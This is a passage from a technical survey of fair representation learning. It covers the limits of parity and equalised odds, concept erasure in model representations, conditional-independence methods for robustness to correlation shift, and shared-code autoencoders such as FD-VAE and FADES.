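Matsui Smola and Smola state the conclusion more broadly in their abstract: "features that scrub out sensitive group information also scrub out all predictive signal". That is true only if the features must hide the group within each outcome class as well as overall. The three-valued code hides gender completely in the ordinary sense and keeps more than three quarters of the information about income. Matsui Smola and Smola argue that a code must meet both conditions for every model built on it to be fair. The two-code methods described earlier require only independence, so the theorem does not rule them out.

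The two criteria together are far more expensive than parity alone. Another of their results gives the lowest error rate of a classifier that satisfies equalised odds and has a given parity gap. For a target that fewer than half the population have, it is

$$P(Y=1)\left(1 - \frac{\text{parity gap}}{\text{base-rate gap}}\right)$$

On the Adult dataset, even a predictor with perfect knowledge must misclassify 6.4 per cent of people to satisfy parity alone. Requiring equalised odds as well raises this to 24.6 per cent, the error rate of a classifier that labels everyone a low earner.

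Most users would accept approximate fairness, and Theorem 6.1 gives the exchange rate. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the parity gap, and let η be the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Matsui Smola and Smola measure predictive signal in a group by the difference between its true-positive rate (TPR) and its false-positive rate (FPR), which is 1 for a perfect decision and 0 for a random one. In each group,

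$$|\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}| \le \frac{\varepsilon + \eta}{|p_0 - p_1|}$$

For a given base-rate gap, each unit of signal thus requires a fixed amount of unfairness, and a larger gap requires more. A perfect decision has exactly the required amount, because its parity gap equals the base-rate gap.

Proposition 6.2 gives a method for reaching other points on the line. The method takes a decision that satisfies equalised odds and replaces it with a constant decision for a randomly chosen fraction of people. If the fraction is one half, the parity gap and the signal both halve, and equalised odds still holds. This works up to the largest signal that any decision with exact equalised odds can have. Beyond that point, more signal requires unequal error rates, and the frontier depends on the data. The method improves parity by ignoring the records of randomly chosen people, which many institutions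 would find hard to defend.

To compute the frontier for a real dataset, Matsui Smola and Smola use a linear program:

1. Train a model to estimate each person's probability that Y = 1, and score people whom the model did not see in training.
2. In each group, predict Y = 1 for scores above a threshold, and choose the threshold at random from a list with adjustable probabilities. The selection rate and both error rates are then weighted averages over the thresholds.
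3. For each limit on ε + η, find the probabilities that give the largest signal.

The program requires each person's group at the time of the decision, because it uses separate thresholds for the two groups. Its results therefore describe what a decision-maker with access to S could do, and a user who has only a code that hides S may do worse.

They ran it on Adult, on 5,278 COMPAS records and on 195,665 Californian records from the American Community Survey (ACS), with income as the target. In the table, the two signal columns give the best result of any threshold rule in each group. The last column is the parity gap that the line requires for a decision with exact equalised odds and the signal of the harder group:

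| Dataset | Groups | Base-rate gap | Signal, easier group | Signal, harder group | Required parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Men, women | 0.199 | 0.730 | 0.633 | 0.126 |
| COMPAS | Black, white | 0.132 | 0.369 | 0.306 | 0.040 |
| ACS | White, non-white | 0.086 | 0.644 | 0.636 | 0.055 |

On all three datasets, exact equalised odds reduced accuracy only for the easier group, because the best decision had the signal of the harder group. On new people, the unfairness of these decisions was 1.09 times what the line requires for Adult, 1.87 times for COMPAS and 1.005 times for the ACS data. Matsui Smola and Smola consider the Adult and ACS results consistent with a rule exactly on the line. They say that the COMPAS test has little power, since a rule with 2.4 times the required unfairness would also have passed.

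They also trained three kinds of fair encoder, each at many settings of its fairness weight. Every result fell below the line, most of them well below it. They acknowledge that this is no evidence for the theorem, because the inequality holds by algebra on any set of people. The results also don't show that the encoders destroyed the signal. When they ran the linear program on scores computed from the encoders' features, at each encoder's best setting, it recovered between 93 and 98 per cent of the signal it had found in the original Adult inputs. On that dataset, much of the shortfall seems to come from the ordinary classifier that turned the features into decisions.

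### Erasing an attribute from a finished representation

Concept erasure removes one attribute from an existing representation, such as a language model's numerical summary of a text. It usually has no particular target and tries to keep everything else. Early methods removed only what a linear classifier could find. This is insufficient because two groups whose data differ can match on any finite list of comparisons and still differ on another, which is the title result of *The Pokémon Theorem*. Matsui Smola and Smola adjusted their three datasets until the groups had the same average for every input feature, and a nonlinear test could still tell them apart. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes erasure that withstands nonlinear classifiers as "largely an open problem".

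*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that if X is the original representation and Z is an erased version independent of S, then I(Z;X) ≤ H(X|S). This is the earlier bound with the whole representation in place of the target. The minimum loss is I(X;S), which is at most the entropy of S. For two equally common groups, the minimum loss is therefore at most one bit, however much information X contains.

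A simple example reaches the limit. Suppose men's representations take the values x₁ and x₂ equally often, and women's take x₃ and x₄ equally often. An erasure function can map x₁ and x₃ to one output and x₂ and x₄ to another. The output is then independent of gender, and anyone who also knows the gender can recover the original representation. This works whenever the groups' distributions differ only in the names of their values.

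*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* treats the limit as out of reach for other distributions, which is correct for deterministic functions. With random assignment, however, the three-valued code reaches the limit on Adult, even though men and women have different base rates. If X consists of a person's gender and income class, the code and gender together determine X, which is the condition for equality in the bound.

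Reaching this limit does not guarantee a useful code. In the four-value example, suppose that x₁ and x₃ belong to high earners and x₂ and x₄ to low earners. Pairing x₁ with x₄ and x₂ with x₃ would preserve just as much information about X, but the output would reveal nothing about income to someone who did not know the person's gender. Erasure only requires the groups' distributions to match, so it leaves open which individuals to pair. *MUtE* (2026) identifies this ambiguity as a fundamental problem and proposes resolving it with the counterfactuals that each pairing implies, that is, what a member of one group would look like in the other.

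Experiments on language models suggest that complete nonlinear erasure is feasible, but that the resulting loss of accuracy on the target varies. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove an attribute in small steps and record accuracy on the target after each one. They measure dependence with a statistic that is zero only under independence, given a suitable family of functions. They tested their method on biographies labelled with profession and gender, and on two sets of social media posts labelled with race. After erasure, the best nonlinear classifier predicted the attribute about as accurately as always guessing the larger group. The best earlier methods left accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above that baseline. As with gender on Adult, reaching the baseline is weaker evidence of erasure when one group is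 much larger than the other.

The loss of accuracy depended on the model that produced the representation. With representations from a DeepSeek model, and with profession labels available during erasure, erasing gender caused only a mild loss of accuracy on profession. Akbari and colleagues take this as a strong sign that the trade-off is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and does not necessarily reflect a link in the real world. A better representation can reduce the loss, but wherever base rates differ, no representation can bring it below the minimum set by Zhao and Gordon's theorem.

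Another of their experiments illustrates this floor. They resampled posts so that 80 per cent of the happy ones and 20 per cent of the sad ones were in African-American English, and erasing race then reduced accuracy by more. They attribute the larger loss to a biased estimate of the dependence. The skew itself is a simpler explanation. If the two classes are equally large, the data have the same proportions as the 100-person example, with a base-rate gap of 0.6, and even a classifier that could label every post correctly would have to misclassify 30 per cent of them to achieve parity.

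Erasing an attribute need not damage information unrelated to it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports a test on synthetic data with three hidden factors, one of which depended on the attribute to an adjustable degree. As that dependence grew, a classifier still could not recover the attribute from the erased representation. The two unrelated factors remained almost perfectly recoverable, while the dependent one became gradually harder to recover.

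*You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) proves a similar limit for removing a concept from an image generator. If the concept is entangled with neighbouring ones, removing it completely must damage them, and removing it less completely reduces the minimum damage proportionally. The results of thirteen removal methods were consistent with this limit.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) fitted a separate linear classifier of the sensitive attribute within each target class, and found that low linear leakage across the whole dataset did not generally imply low leakage among people who share a target label. By Theorem 5.1, when base rates differ, any code that is fully independent of S and still useful for predicting Y must have some leakage within the target classes.

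## The view that codes should be independent only once an attribute is known

Funke and colleagues propose the reverse. Their codes may depend on each other across the whole population, but must be independent among people who share a value of either attribute:

$$I(z_Y;z_S|Y) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(z_Y;z_S|S) = 0$$

Any code z_Y that recovers Y must also contain the information Y reveals about S. Marginal independence penalises z_Y for containing this information. Conditional independence given Y allows it and rules out only further information about S.

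Funke and colleagues focus more on robustness than on fairness. They train a model on data with one correlation between the attributes and test it on data with a different one, a change called a correlation shift. They use accuracy after the shift to measure how well the model has separated the attributes.

### The common-cause diagram

Suppose that a collection of photographs takes most of its men from advertisements and most of its women from passports. Most of the men are smiling and most of the women are not, although neither attribute causes the other. The source of the photograph is a common cause, c:

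$$z_Y \leftarrow Y \leftarrow c \rightarrow S \rightarrow z_S$$

Each arrow points from a cause to its effect. If you know only that z_S encodes a man, you can infer that he probably comes from an advertisement, that he is probably smiling, and therefore what z_Y probably looks like. If you already know that he is smiling, knowing his gender doesn't help you predict z_Y. The codes are therefore independent once you know either attribute. They are also independent once you know the common cause, c, but datasets rarely record it, whereas a supervised method already has the attribute labels.

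The chain would also break if one attribute caused the other directly, because every link between the codes would still pass through both attributes. The common cause matters instead because a correlation that comes from how someone assembled the data may not hold in the next dataset, so a model should not rely on it.

The diagram does rule out S affecting how Y appears in the input. This condition fails when S is age and the input is an electrocardiogram, because heart conditions look very different on the electrocardiograms of children and adults (Makar and D'Amour, 2022, *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*).

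### The linear example

Funke and colleagues' linear example, which appeared earlier as an illustration of the impossibility result, also includes a test of conditional independence. Y and S each have a variance of 1, and x_Y and x_S are the model's noisy observations of them. The table gives the share of the attributes' variance that the predictions account for:

| Training objective | Training data (correlation 0.8) | Test data (correlation 0) | Prediction of Y |
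|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 91.9% | 87.6% | 0.81x_Y + 0.14x_S |
| Labels and marginal independence | 69.8% | 65.0% | 1.07x_Y − 0.46x_S |
| Labels and conditional independence | 90.9% | 90.9% | 0.91x_Y |

Two details in the paper do not match these results. It states a noise variance of 0.01, but the percentages fit a variance of 0.1. At 0.01, labels alone would account for 99.0 per cent of the variance in training. The paper also gives the last prediction as x_Y, which would yield 90.0 per cent. Getting 90.9 per cent requires dividing x_Y by 1.1.

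A model trained with labels alone adds a little of x_S to its prediction of Y to compensate for the noise, which increases its error on uncorrelated data. If the correlation reverses to −0.8, the same model is 83.3 per cent accurate, while the model with conditional independence stays at 90.9 per cent. On the training data, conditional independence lowers accuracy by one percentage point compared with labels alone.

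The weight on x_S in predicting Y depends on the noise. Without noise, x_Y gives Y exactly, so the weight is zero. The weight rises to 0.25 at a noise variance of 0.6 and then falls, because x_S becomes too noisy to help. This fits Funke and colleagues' finding that training with labels alone fails worst when the correlation is strong and the noise is moderate.

Requiring marginal independence makes the model overcorrect. It has to subtract almost half of x_S from its prediction of Y to cancel the correlation in the training data. Uncorrelated data has no correlation to cancel, so the same subtraction gives codes that were exactly independent in training a correlation of −0.73. Without noise, independent codes can account for at most (1 + √(1 − ρ²))/2 of the variance, or 80 per cent here. This limit, given earlier, is the square of the average of √(1 + ρ) and √(1 − ρ), which are the spreads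 of the data along its long and short axes. Conditionally independent codes account for all the variance when there is no noise, whatever the correlation.

A short calculation shows why the two conditions give the right codes. The codes have the form z_Y = ax_Y + bx_S and z_S = dx_Y + ex_S. Given Y, x_Y varies only through its noise, with variance 0.1, while x_S still has variance 0.46, so the covariance of the codes is 0.1ad + 0.46be. Given S, it is 0.46ad + 0.1be. Both can be zero only if ad and be are both zero, which means neither observation can appear in both codes. Since each code has to predict its own attribute, z_Y uses only x_Y and z_S uses only x_S. One condition alone would not be enough, because the two terms in the covariance could cancel.

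### The shuffling algorithm

For photographs no such formula exists, so Funke and colleagues train the encoder against a discriminator. The procedure resembles the one for the Flexibly Fair VAE, except that it shuffles codes only among examples with the same attribute value:

1. The encoder turns a batch of examples into pairs of codes, and a linear classifier predicts each attribute from its own code.
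2. The program picks an attribute and a value, such as "smiling", and selects the examples in the batch that have it.
3. It shuffles z_S among the selected examples, so that one smiling person's z_Y ends up beside another smiling person's z_S.
4. The discriminator receives a pair of codes and the attribute value, and learns to tell real pairs from shuffled ones.
5. The encoder adjusts its weights to make the classifiers right and the discriminator wrong.
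6. The program repeats steps 2 to 5 for every value of both attributes.

In the earlier example of 100 people, shuffling across everyone let the discriminator use the correlation between income and gender to tell real pairs from shuffled ones. If the program shuffles only among the high earners, 20 per cent of the shuffled pairs contain a woman's code, the same share as among the real pairs. The discriminator then does no better than chance even when the codes for income and gender are perfect, so training doesn't push the encoder to make them less accurate.

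The algorithm does not suit a VAE with the usual objective, which encourages all the numbers in the code to be independent of each other. This brings the original conflict back, so Funke and colleagues used plain encoders instead.

### Occluded digits and smiling faces

The first realistic test used pictures of two handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, side by side, each a 3 or an 8. In the training pictures, the two digits usually matched. Grey patches hid parts of the digits, and an 8 with its left side hidden can look like a 3, so a model has a reason to guess an unclear digit from its neighbour. Funke and colleagues varied how much was hidden and tested on correlations from −1 to 1. Training with labels alone or with marginal independence failed when the correlation changed, while training with conditional independence gave consistent accuracy.

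They also ran a synthetic classification task with up to ten attributes, and conditional independence again performed better. That result is weaker evidence of how well the algorithm works, because they did not train this model. They knew the ideal encoder, used it directly and confirmed that the discriminator could not do better than chance.

The CelebA test is the most informative, since its difficulties come from real photographs. Funke and colleagues chose gender and smiling because they took them to be causally unrelated. The table adds conditional independence to the error rates given earlier, which are for validation photographs with the training correlation of 0.8. The rates in brackets are for photographs with CelebA's natural correlation:

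| Group | Labels alone | With marginal independence | With conditional independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smiling women (common) | 4% (4%) | 24% (23%) | 9% (10%) |
| Smiling men (common) | 5% (4%) | 28% (28%) | 9% (9%) |
| Smiling women (rare) | 33% (29%) | 11% (12%) | 19% (20%) |
| Non-smiling men (rare) | 49% (51%) | 26% (31%) | 25% (29%) |

Which model has the lowest overall error rate depends on how often each combination occurs. If men and women are equally common, and so are smiling and not smiling, a correlation of 0.8 puts 90 per cent of the photographs in the two common groups. The overall error rates are then about 8 per cent for labels alone, 25 per cent with marginal independence and 10 per cent with conditional independence. If all four groups are equally common and the error rate within each group stays the same, the overall rates are 23, 22 and 16 per cent, in the same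 order. If the correlation reverses, they are 37, 19 and 21 per cent, so marginal independence does slightly better than conditional independence. Funke and colleagues do not treat this as an advantage, because the same model does so badly on data like its training set.

Conditional independence did not fully separate the attributes either. If mistakes about smiling depended only on whether the person was smiling, and mistakes about gender only on gender, the common and rare groups would have roughly the same average error rate. With conditional independence, the averages were 9 per cent for the common groups and 22 per cent for the rare ones, so the model still relied on the correlation to some extent, though far less than with labels alone (4.5 and 41 per cent).

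A second measurement supports the point about overcorrection. On uncorrelated photographs, the mutual information score between the codes was 0.302 for the model trained with labels alone, 0.111 for the model trained for marginal independence and 0.042 for the model trained for conditional independence. On these new photographs, the codes were more dependent on each other after training for marginal independence than after training for conditional independence.

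These experiments used a small encoder, with three layers of 50 units, on 64-by-64-pixel images. A larger network trained with labels alone might make fewer mistakes, leaving less for the penalty to correct.

### Equalised odds without parity

For a fairness method, the useful half of the requirement is independence given Y. Suppose that S can be read from z_S without error. The data processing inequality, applied among people with the same Y, then gives

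$$I(z_Y;S|Y) \le I(z_Y;z_S|Y) = 0$$

So z_Y has the same distribution for men and women in the same income class, and so does any prediction computed from it. Such predictions satisfy equalised odds, as defined in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). Hu and Chen prove a similar result for codes that are independent within clusters of the data.

As with the Flexibly Fair VAE, the guarantee is only as good as the sensitive code. In general,

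$$I(z_Y;S|Y) \le I(z_Y;z_S|Y) + H(S|z_S,Y)$$

so every bit about gender that z_S fails to capture is a bit that z_Y may leak.

A model can reach the same result without a sensitive code. In *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*, Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) trained a single code against two adversaries, one for each value of Y, which were trained to predict the group from the code. They proved that if the code has the same distribution in both groups within each value of Y, every classifier that uses it satisfies equalised odds.

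Parity is another matter. Under equalised odds the groups' predicted rates differ only because their base rates do:

$$\text{parity gap} = |p_0 - p_1| \cdot |\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}|$$

On Adult, a classifier that finds 80 per cent of the high earners and wrongly labels 10 per cent of the low earners would have a parity gap of 0.14. Zhao, Coston and colleagues prove that the parity gap cannot exceed the base-rate gap. They present this as an advantage because the method adds no disparity to what the labels already contain. But the method does little for anyone who wants the code to hide gender, because z_Y still reveals as much about gender as income does.

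Makar and D'Amour link this criterion to robustness. They assume that Y and S both cause the input, as pneumonia and a patient's sex both affect a chest X-ray, and that part of the input depends on Y alone. If a model's scores satisfy equalised odds, men and women with the same diagnosis have the same average loss, so changing the proportion of women among the sick or the healthy leaves the total loss unchanged. They also prove that the most accurate model with this stability satisfies equalised odds and violates parity whenever Y and S correlate.

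These results depend on which variables cause which. When S affects the input and the input affects Y, Makar and D'Amour report that marginal independence can be compatible with the best predictor under a related robustness criterion. The Adult dataset seems closer to this case, since education and working hours help determine income. The argument for conditional independence is therefore stronger for photographs and scans than for many of the tabular datasets in the fairness literature.

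### Small groups and missing labels

Conditioning on an attribute divides each batch into smaller groups. Makar and D'Amour tested the consequences on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. They resampled it so that 30 per cent of the patients had pneumonia, 90 per cent of those with pneumonia were women and 90 per cent of the healthy patients were men. They compared an ordinary network with three that were penalised when their representations differed between men and women. The penalty applied across all patients in the first, among patients with the same diagnosis in the second, and across all patients after reweighting in the third.

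The ordinary network was the most accurate on data like its training set, but its accuracy fell quickly as the correlation changed. The marginal penalty made the network depend on sex in the opposite direction, as in the linear example. The conditional penalty should have removed the dependence on sex but removed only part of it. Makar and D'Amour attribute this to dividing the batches. A typical batch of 64 had about 19 patients with pneumonia, and only two of them were men, too few for a reliable comparison.

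Reweighting worked better. It gives more weight to patients with rare combinations of diagnosis and sex, so that the two are unrelated in the weighted data, and then compares all the men with all the women. Reweighting is not always the safer choice, because very skewed data make the weights erratic. Makar and D'Amour suggest checking whether the conditional penalty has similar values on training and validation data, and switching to reweighting if it does not.

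Funke and colleagues' algorithm also needs labels for both attributes, although not for every example. They repeated the CelebA experiment with as few as 513 labels per attribute for 10,260 photographs, and conditional independence still did better under correlation shift than the other objectives. A photograph with a label for only one attribute is still useful, because the algorithm can shuffle it among others with the same label.

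Shuffling within a value also requires attributes with a limited number of values. With income, for instance, there may be no two people with exactly the same value, so nobody could exchange codes. The computation required also grows with the number of attributes and values, while the computation for the marginal penalty stays constant.

Dunion, McInroe and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Mutual Information for Disentangled Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, avoided both requirements for agents that learn by trial and error. They illustrate the problem with a self-driving car that trains where aggressive drivers often have green cars. Their method conditions each number in the code on its own previous value and the agent's previous action, which need no labels, and shuffles that number among the examples with the most similar histories. In simulated control tasks with misleading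 colours, this raised the average reward under new correlations by 77 per cent compared with the same learning algorithm alone. Strictly, the diagram requires conditioning on the agent's whole history, but they used only the latest step because longer histories slowed learning.

### Correlations within an attribute value

Hu and Chen's objection about subgroups within a label, such as strolling and brisk walking, goes deeper, because more labels of the same kind would not answer it. They tested it on coloured digits. The target was whether a digit was odd or even, and in training both this property and the individual digits correlated with colour. They report the following accuracy:

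| Method | Same correlation as in training | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 95.4% | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Independence given the attribute | 70.9% | 65.0% | 58.5% |
| Independence given discovered subgroups | 95.4% | 89.9% | 85.2% |

Funke and colleagues' method, in the second row, did worse than labels alone even on data like its training set, so the correlation shift cannot explain the gap. If 2s are usually red and 8s usually green, an encoder that must make "even" digits independent of colour has to blur the differences between a 2 and an 8. Those differences also distinguish even digits from odd ones.

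Requiring codes to be independent given the attributes can also make the other attribute harder to predict. In a synthetic test with four attributes, a model trained with labels alone predicted the fourth, which had no subgroups of its own, with 99.9 per cent accuracy. Adding the independence requirement reduced this to 52.5 per cent, because the fourth attribute correlated with subgroups of the first.

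Hu and Chen deliberately built these correlations into the data. On four sets of sensor recordings with natural correlations, training for conditional independence performed within one percentage point of training on labels alone on three sets, and six points better on the fourth. So hidden subgroups can ruin the method, but it is less clear how often they do in practice.

Their own method alternates between finding clusters among the codes for each attribute value and making the codes independent within each cluster. On all seven real datasets, it was the most accurate of the methods they compared. However, finer conditioning can be a problem for fairness. If z_Y records which subgroup a person belongs to, and the subgroups differ in their share of women, then z_Y depends on gender among people with the same Y, and equalised odds no longer holds. The subgroup information may be useful for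 robust prediction, but it has to be removed to get equal error rates.

### Which correlations to disregard

The method removes a model's reliance on whichever correlation its user selects, even if that correlation is useful. For example, keyboards and monitors tend to appear together, and a model that recognises office equipment may benefit from using this correlation. Funke and colleagues say that the user has to know in advance which correlations the model should not use. They consider this clear in fairness, where race or gender should not affect the result. For other cases, they suggest comparing several training environments to see which correlations change.

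Even in fairness applications, conditioning on Y assumes that the labels are correct. In the earlier example, a bank's records wrongly mark half of the reliable women as defaulters. A model could satisfy equalised odds on those records and still repeat the bank's mistake.

Researchers have not settled on conditional independence as the standard. *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) still penalises marginal dependence between the codes for two highly correlated attributes. *Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) does not rely on statistical independence and instead defines the underlying factors by how each one acts on the data, which does not change when the correlation does. *CAD-VAE* keeps the conditional requirement but conditions on a learned third code instead of the labels.

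## The view that a third code should hold what the attributes share

Funke and colleagues let z_Y keep everything that Y reveals about S. Three variational autoencoders, FD-VAE, FADES and CAD-VAE, instead put this shared information in a third code, z_R, which a classifier can use alongside z_Y or z_S.

### How much the shared code must carry

With three codes, a model can recover both attributes exactly while keeping the codes fully independent. In the earlier example of 100 people, 40 of the 50 men and 10 of the 50 women have high incomes. Here z_R can be gender, and z_S can be empty. z_Y can be the three-valued code described earlier for Adult, with 20 per cent of each gender at the top, 60 per cent in the middle and 20 per cent at the bottom. The three codes are then mutually independent, z_R determines gender, and z_Y and z_R together determine income.

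z_R does not need to contain all of gender. If the three codes are mutually independent, then once z_R is known, Y varies only with z_Y and S only with z_S, so Y and S must be independent given z_R. Conversely, for any z_R with this property, an encoder can construct a z_Y and a z_S that complete the set of mutually independent codes.

The information theorist Aaron Wyner asked in 1975 how much information a hidden variable must carry to make two others conditionally independent, as Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, recount. His answer, the common information, is therefore the least that z_R can carry about the two attributes:

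$$C(Y;S) = \inf I(Y,S;z_R) \quad\text{such that}\quad I(Y;S|z_R)=0$$

Exact formulas exist for only a few cases. One of them, given in *On Wyner's Common Information in the Gaussian Case* (2019), covers two evenly split yes-or-no attributes that disagree for a fraction d of people:

$$C = 1 + h(d) - 2h\left(\frac{1-\sqrt{1-2d}}{2}\right)$$

Here h(p) is the entropy in bits of a coin that lands heads with probability p. In the example, gender and income class depart from the usual pattern for 20 people in 100, so d is 0.2 and C is 0.71 bits. The mutual information between the two labels is only 0.28 bits, so z_R has to carry about two and a half times that much.

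An encoder can reach this minimum with a two-valued z_R. It assigns 1 to 98.4 per cent of high-earning men and 0 to 98.4 per cent of low-earning women, and chooses between the two values with equal probability for high-earning women and low-earning men. Among people with z_R = 1, 88.7 per cent are men and 88.7 per cent have high incomes, and sex and income are independent within that group.

*Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions* (2022) explains the same quantity in terms of data compression. A sender conveys Y to one receiver and S to another, using one message that both receive and a private message for each. The common information is the size of the smallest shared message that keeps the total length close to its minimum, the joint entropy of Y and S. In the example, the shared message needs 0.71 bits per person and each private message needs 0.51, which together make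 up the joint entropy of 1.72 bits.

FADES and CAD-VAE both describe the contents of z_R as the intersection of Y and S. Péter Gács and János Körner defined a strict version of this in 1973, as the information that can be worked out with certainty from either variable alone. Karakasis and Saad note that it is zero for most distributions of practical interest. It is zero in the example because all four combinations of gender and income occur, so there is nothing you could work out with certainty from gender alone and also from income alone. The encoder therefore cannot put only shared information into z_R, and has to include some of what is specific to each attribute as well.

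Common information exceeds mutual information by the largest proportion when the correlation is weak. For two attributes that follow bell curves with correlation ρ, the common information is ½ log((1+|ρ|)/(1−|ρ|)). At a correlation of 0.8, this is 1.58 bits, while the mutual information is 0.74 bits. At 0.2, the common information is 0.29 bits, ten times the mutual information of 0.03 bits.

### Where the dependence goes

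A shared code can also carry too much. If z_R contains both labels, then z_Y and z_S can be empty, and every independence requirement holds without the model having separated anything. The table compares four possible shared codes for the 100-person example. In each case the codes are mutually independent, z_Y and z_R together determine income, and z_Y is as useful on its own as those conditions allow:

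| Contents of z_R | Information about the two labels | Accuracy on income from z_Y alone | Accuracy on gender from z_Y and z_R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 bit | 70% | 100% |
| Wyner's variable | 0.71 bits | 61% | 89% |
| Income class | 1 bit | 50% | 80% |
| Both labels | 1.72 bits | 50% | 100% |

Predictions from z_Y alone are independent of gender, so Zhao and Gordon's lower bound on error applies to them. The base-rate gap is 0.6, which limits accuracy to 70 per cent. If the shared code, z_R, is Wyner's variable, the maximum accuracy is lower still, because z_Y must also be independent of z_R, which predicts income better than gender does.

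A classifier that also uses z_R can recover income exactly, but its predictions then depend on gender as strongly as income does. The codes may reveal more about gender than the predictions do. With Wyner's variable, someone can guess gender with 89 per cent accuracy from z_Y and z_R, but with only 80 per cent accuracy from the income class.

A third code therefore moves the dependence into z_R without removing it. A user who leaves out z_R loses accuracy in exchange for independence, and including it brings the dependence back. It is not yet clear whether trained models reach a useful compromise.

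### FD-VAE

In 2021 Park, Hwang and colleagues, in *Learning Disentangled Representation for Fair Facial Attribute Classification via Fairness-aware Information Alignment*, described a model called FD-VAE. The same four researchers had written *README*. They added two losses to the usual VAE objective:

- The disentanglement loss penalises dependence among z_Y, z_S and z_R. It uses a discriminator and shuffled codes, like the Flexibly Fair VAE.
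- The decorrelation loss trains z_Y to predict Y and z_S to predict S. It also trains adversaries to predict S from z_Y and Y from z_S, and the encoder learns to make them fail.

The shared information ends up in z_R even though no loss specifies what z_R should contain. The adversaries remove this information from the other two codes, but the decoder still needs it to rebuild the picture. As in *README*, the objective also requires z_Y to predict Y alone, so part of the original conflict remains.

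After training, Park and colleagues freeze the encoder and discard z_S. They pass z_R through one more layer, which they train to help predict Y while an adversary tries to predict S from the layer's output. They then add the re-encoded z_R to z_Y and give the sum to the classifier.

This adversary checks only the re-encoded z_R, so the sum can still reveal S. Suppose z_Y and the re-encoded z_R are two independent coin tosses, each worth +1 or −1, and S records whether they match. Neither toss alone reveals anything about S, but their sum is zero exactly when they differ, so it reveals S completely. An adversary that read the sum would prevent this leak.

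The main experiment used CelebA, with attractiveness as the target and gender as the sensitive attribute. The odds gap is the average difference between men and women in true-positive and true-negative rates. A classifier on an ordinary VAE's code had an accuracy of 70.6 per cent and an odds gap of 28.7 percentage points. With FD-VAE, the accuracy was 64.1 per cent and the odds gap 4.9 points. Much of the lost accuracy came from no longer exploiting the correlation, since accuracy fell only from 65.3 to 63.5 per cent when the four combinations of gender and attractiveness were weighted equally. Plain adversarial training had a similar accuracy of 64.5 per cent, but an odds gap of 10.7 points.

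Park and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict each attribute from each code:

| Code | Accuracy on attractiveness | Accuracy on gender |
|---|---|---|
| Target code, z_Y | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Sensitive code, z_S | 56.6% | 67.3% |
| Shared code, z_R | 67.2% | 68.9% |

The shared code, z_R, predicted the target better than the target code did, and gender better than the sensitive code did. One would expect this if z_R had absorbed far more than what the attributes share. The target code hid gender fairly well, because predicting gender from it was only slightly more accurate than guessing "woman" every time, which would be right for about 60 per cent of the photographs.

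Their ablation, which adds the parts of the method one at a time, shows the relocation directly:

| What the classifier reads | Accuracy | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensitive code of the Flexibly Fair VAE | 62.2% | 16.6 |
| z_Y, after adding the decorrelation loss but no z_R | 64.1% | 5.7 |
| z_Y, after adding z_R to the model | 60.3% | 2.1 |
| z_Y and the original z_R | 67.1% | 20.8 |
| z_Y and the re-encoded z_R | 64.1% | 4.9 |

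Without z_R, the classifier was fair but inaccurate. Adding the original z_R raised accuracy by 6.8 points but made the odds gap ten times as large. Re-encoding z_R gave a compromise between the two, but a model with no shared code reached the same accuracy as the re-encoded version with an odds gap only 0.8 points larger. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the decorrelation loss and little from the third code.

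Park and colleagues built a training set from UTKFace with four women to every man among people under 35 and four men to every woman among older people, the same proportions as in the 100-person example. On a balanced test set, FD-VAE reduced the odds gap for predicting age from 29.8 to 2.9 points, but accuracy fell from 60.7 to 54.1 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent of random guessing.

### FADES

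Jang and Wang have two classifiers read the shared code during training, one for Y that sees z_Y and z_R, and one for S that sees z_S and z_R. Their model, FADES, also has a fourth code for anything irrelevant to both attributes, such as the background of a picture. They add three penalties:

1. The conditional mutual information loss is ½[I(Ŝ;Y|z_R) + I(Ŷ;S|z_R)], where Ŷ and Ŝ are the classifiers' predictions. It penalises any dependence between the attributes that z_R does not explain.
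2. The total correlation loss uses a discriminator and shuffling to make z_Y, z_S and z_R independent of one another.
3. The regularisation loss is −[H(Ŷ|z_R) + H(Ŝ|z_R)]. It rewards the model for being uncertain about both attributes when it sees only z_R.

To estimate I(Ŷ;S|z_R), the program pairs one person's z_R with the z_Y of everyone in the batch and averages the predictions. It then repeats this with only the men's z_Y, and again with only the women's. If all three averages agree, the prediction doesn't depend on gender once z_R is known. Pairing codes from different people makes sense only if z_Y and z_R are independent, which is one reason for the second penalty.

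Suppose z_Y is the income class, z_S is gender and z_R is Wyner's variable. The predictions are then independent given z_R, but z_Y and z_S correlate as strongly as the labels do. This solution satisfies conditional independence, so the second penalty, the total correlation loss, is needed to exclude it.

The third penalty stops z_R from taking everything. Without it, the model could put both labels in z_R and satisfy the other two penalties with empty target and sensitive codes. It also has an exact link to Wyner's quantity. If Y and S are independent given z_R and the classifiers are always right, then

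$$H(\hat Y|z_R) + H(\hat S|z_R) = H(Y,S) - I(Y,S;z_R)$$

Under those conditions, maximizing the left-hand side is the same as minimizing the information in z_R, and the optimum is the common information. In the 100-person example, the two entropies sum to at most 1.02 bits. An empty z_R would raise the total to 2 bits, but Y and S would no longer be independent given z_R. The weight on the third penalty therefore has to be moderate.

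Jang and Wang found such an optimum on UTKFace. They varied the weight from 0 to 1 and got the best results near 0.5. Above that, unfairness increased, and they suggest that the penalty was forcing the shared information back into z_Y and z_S.

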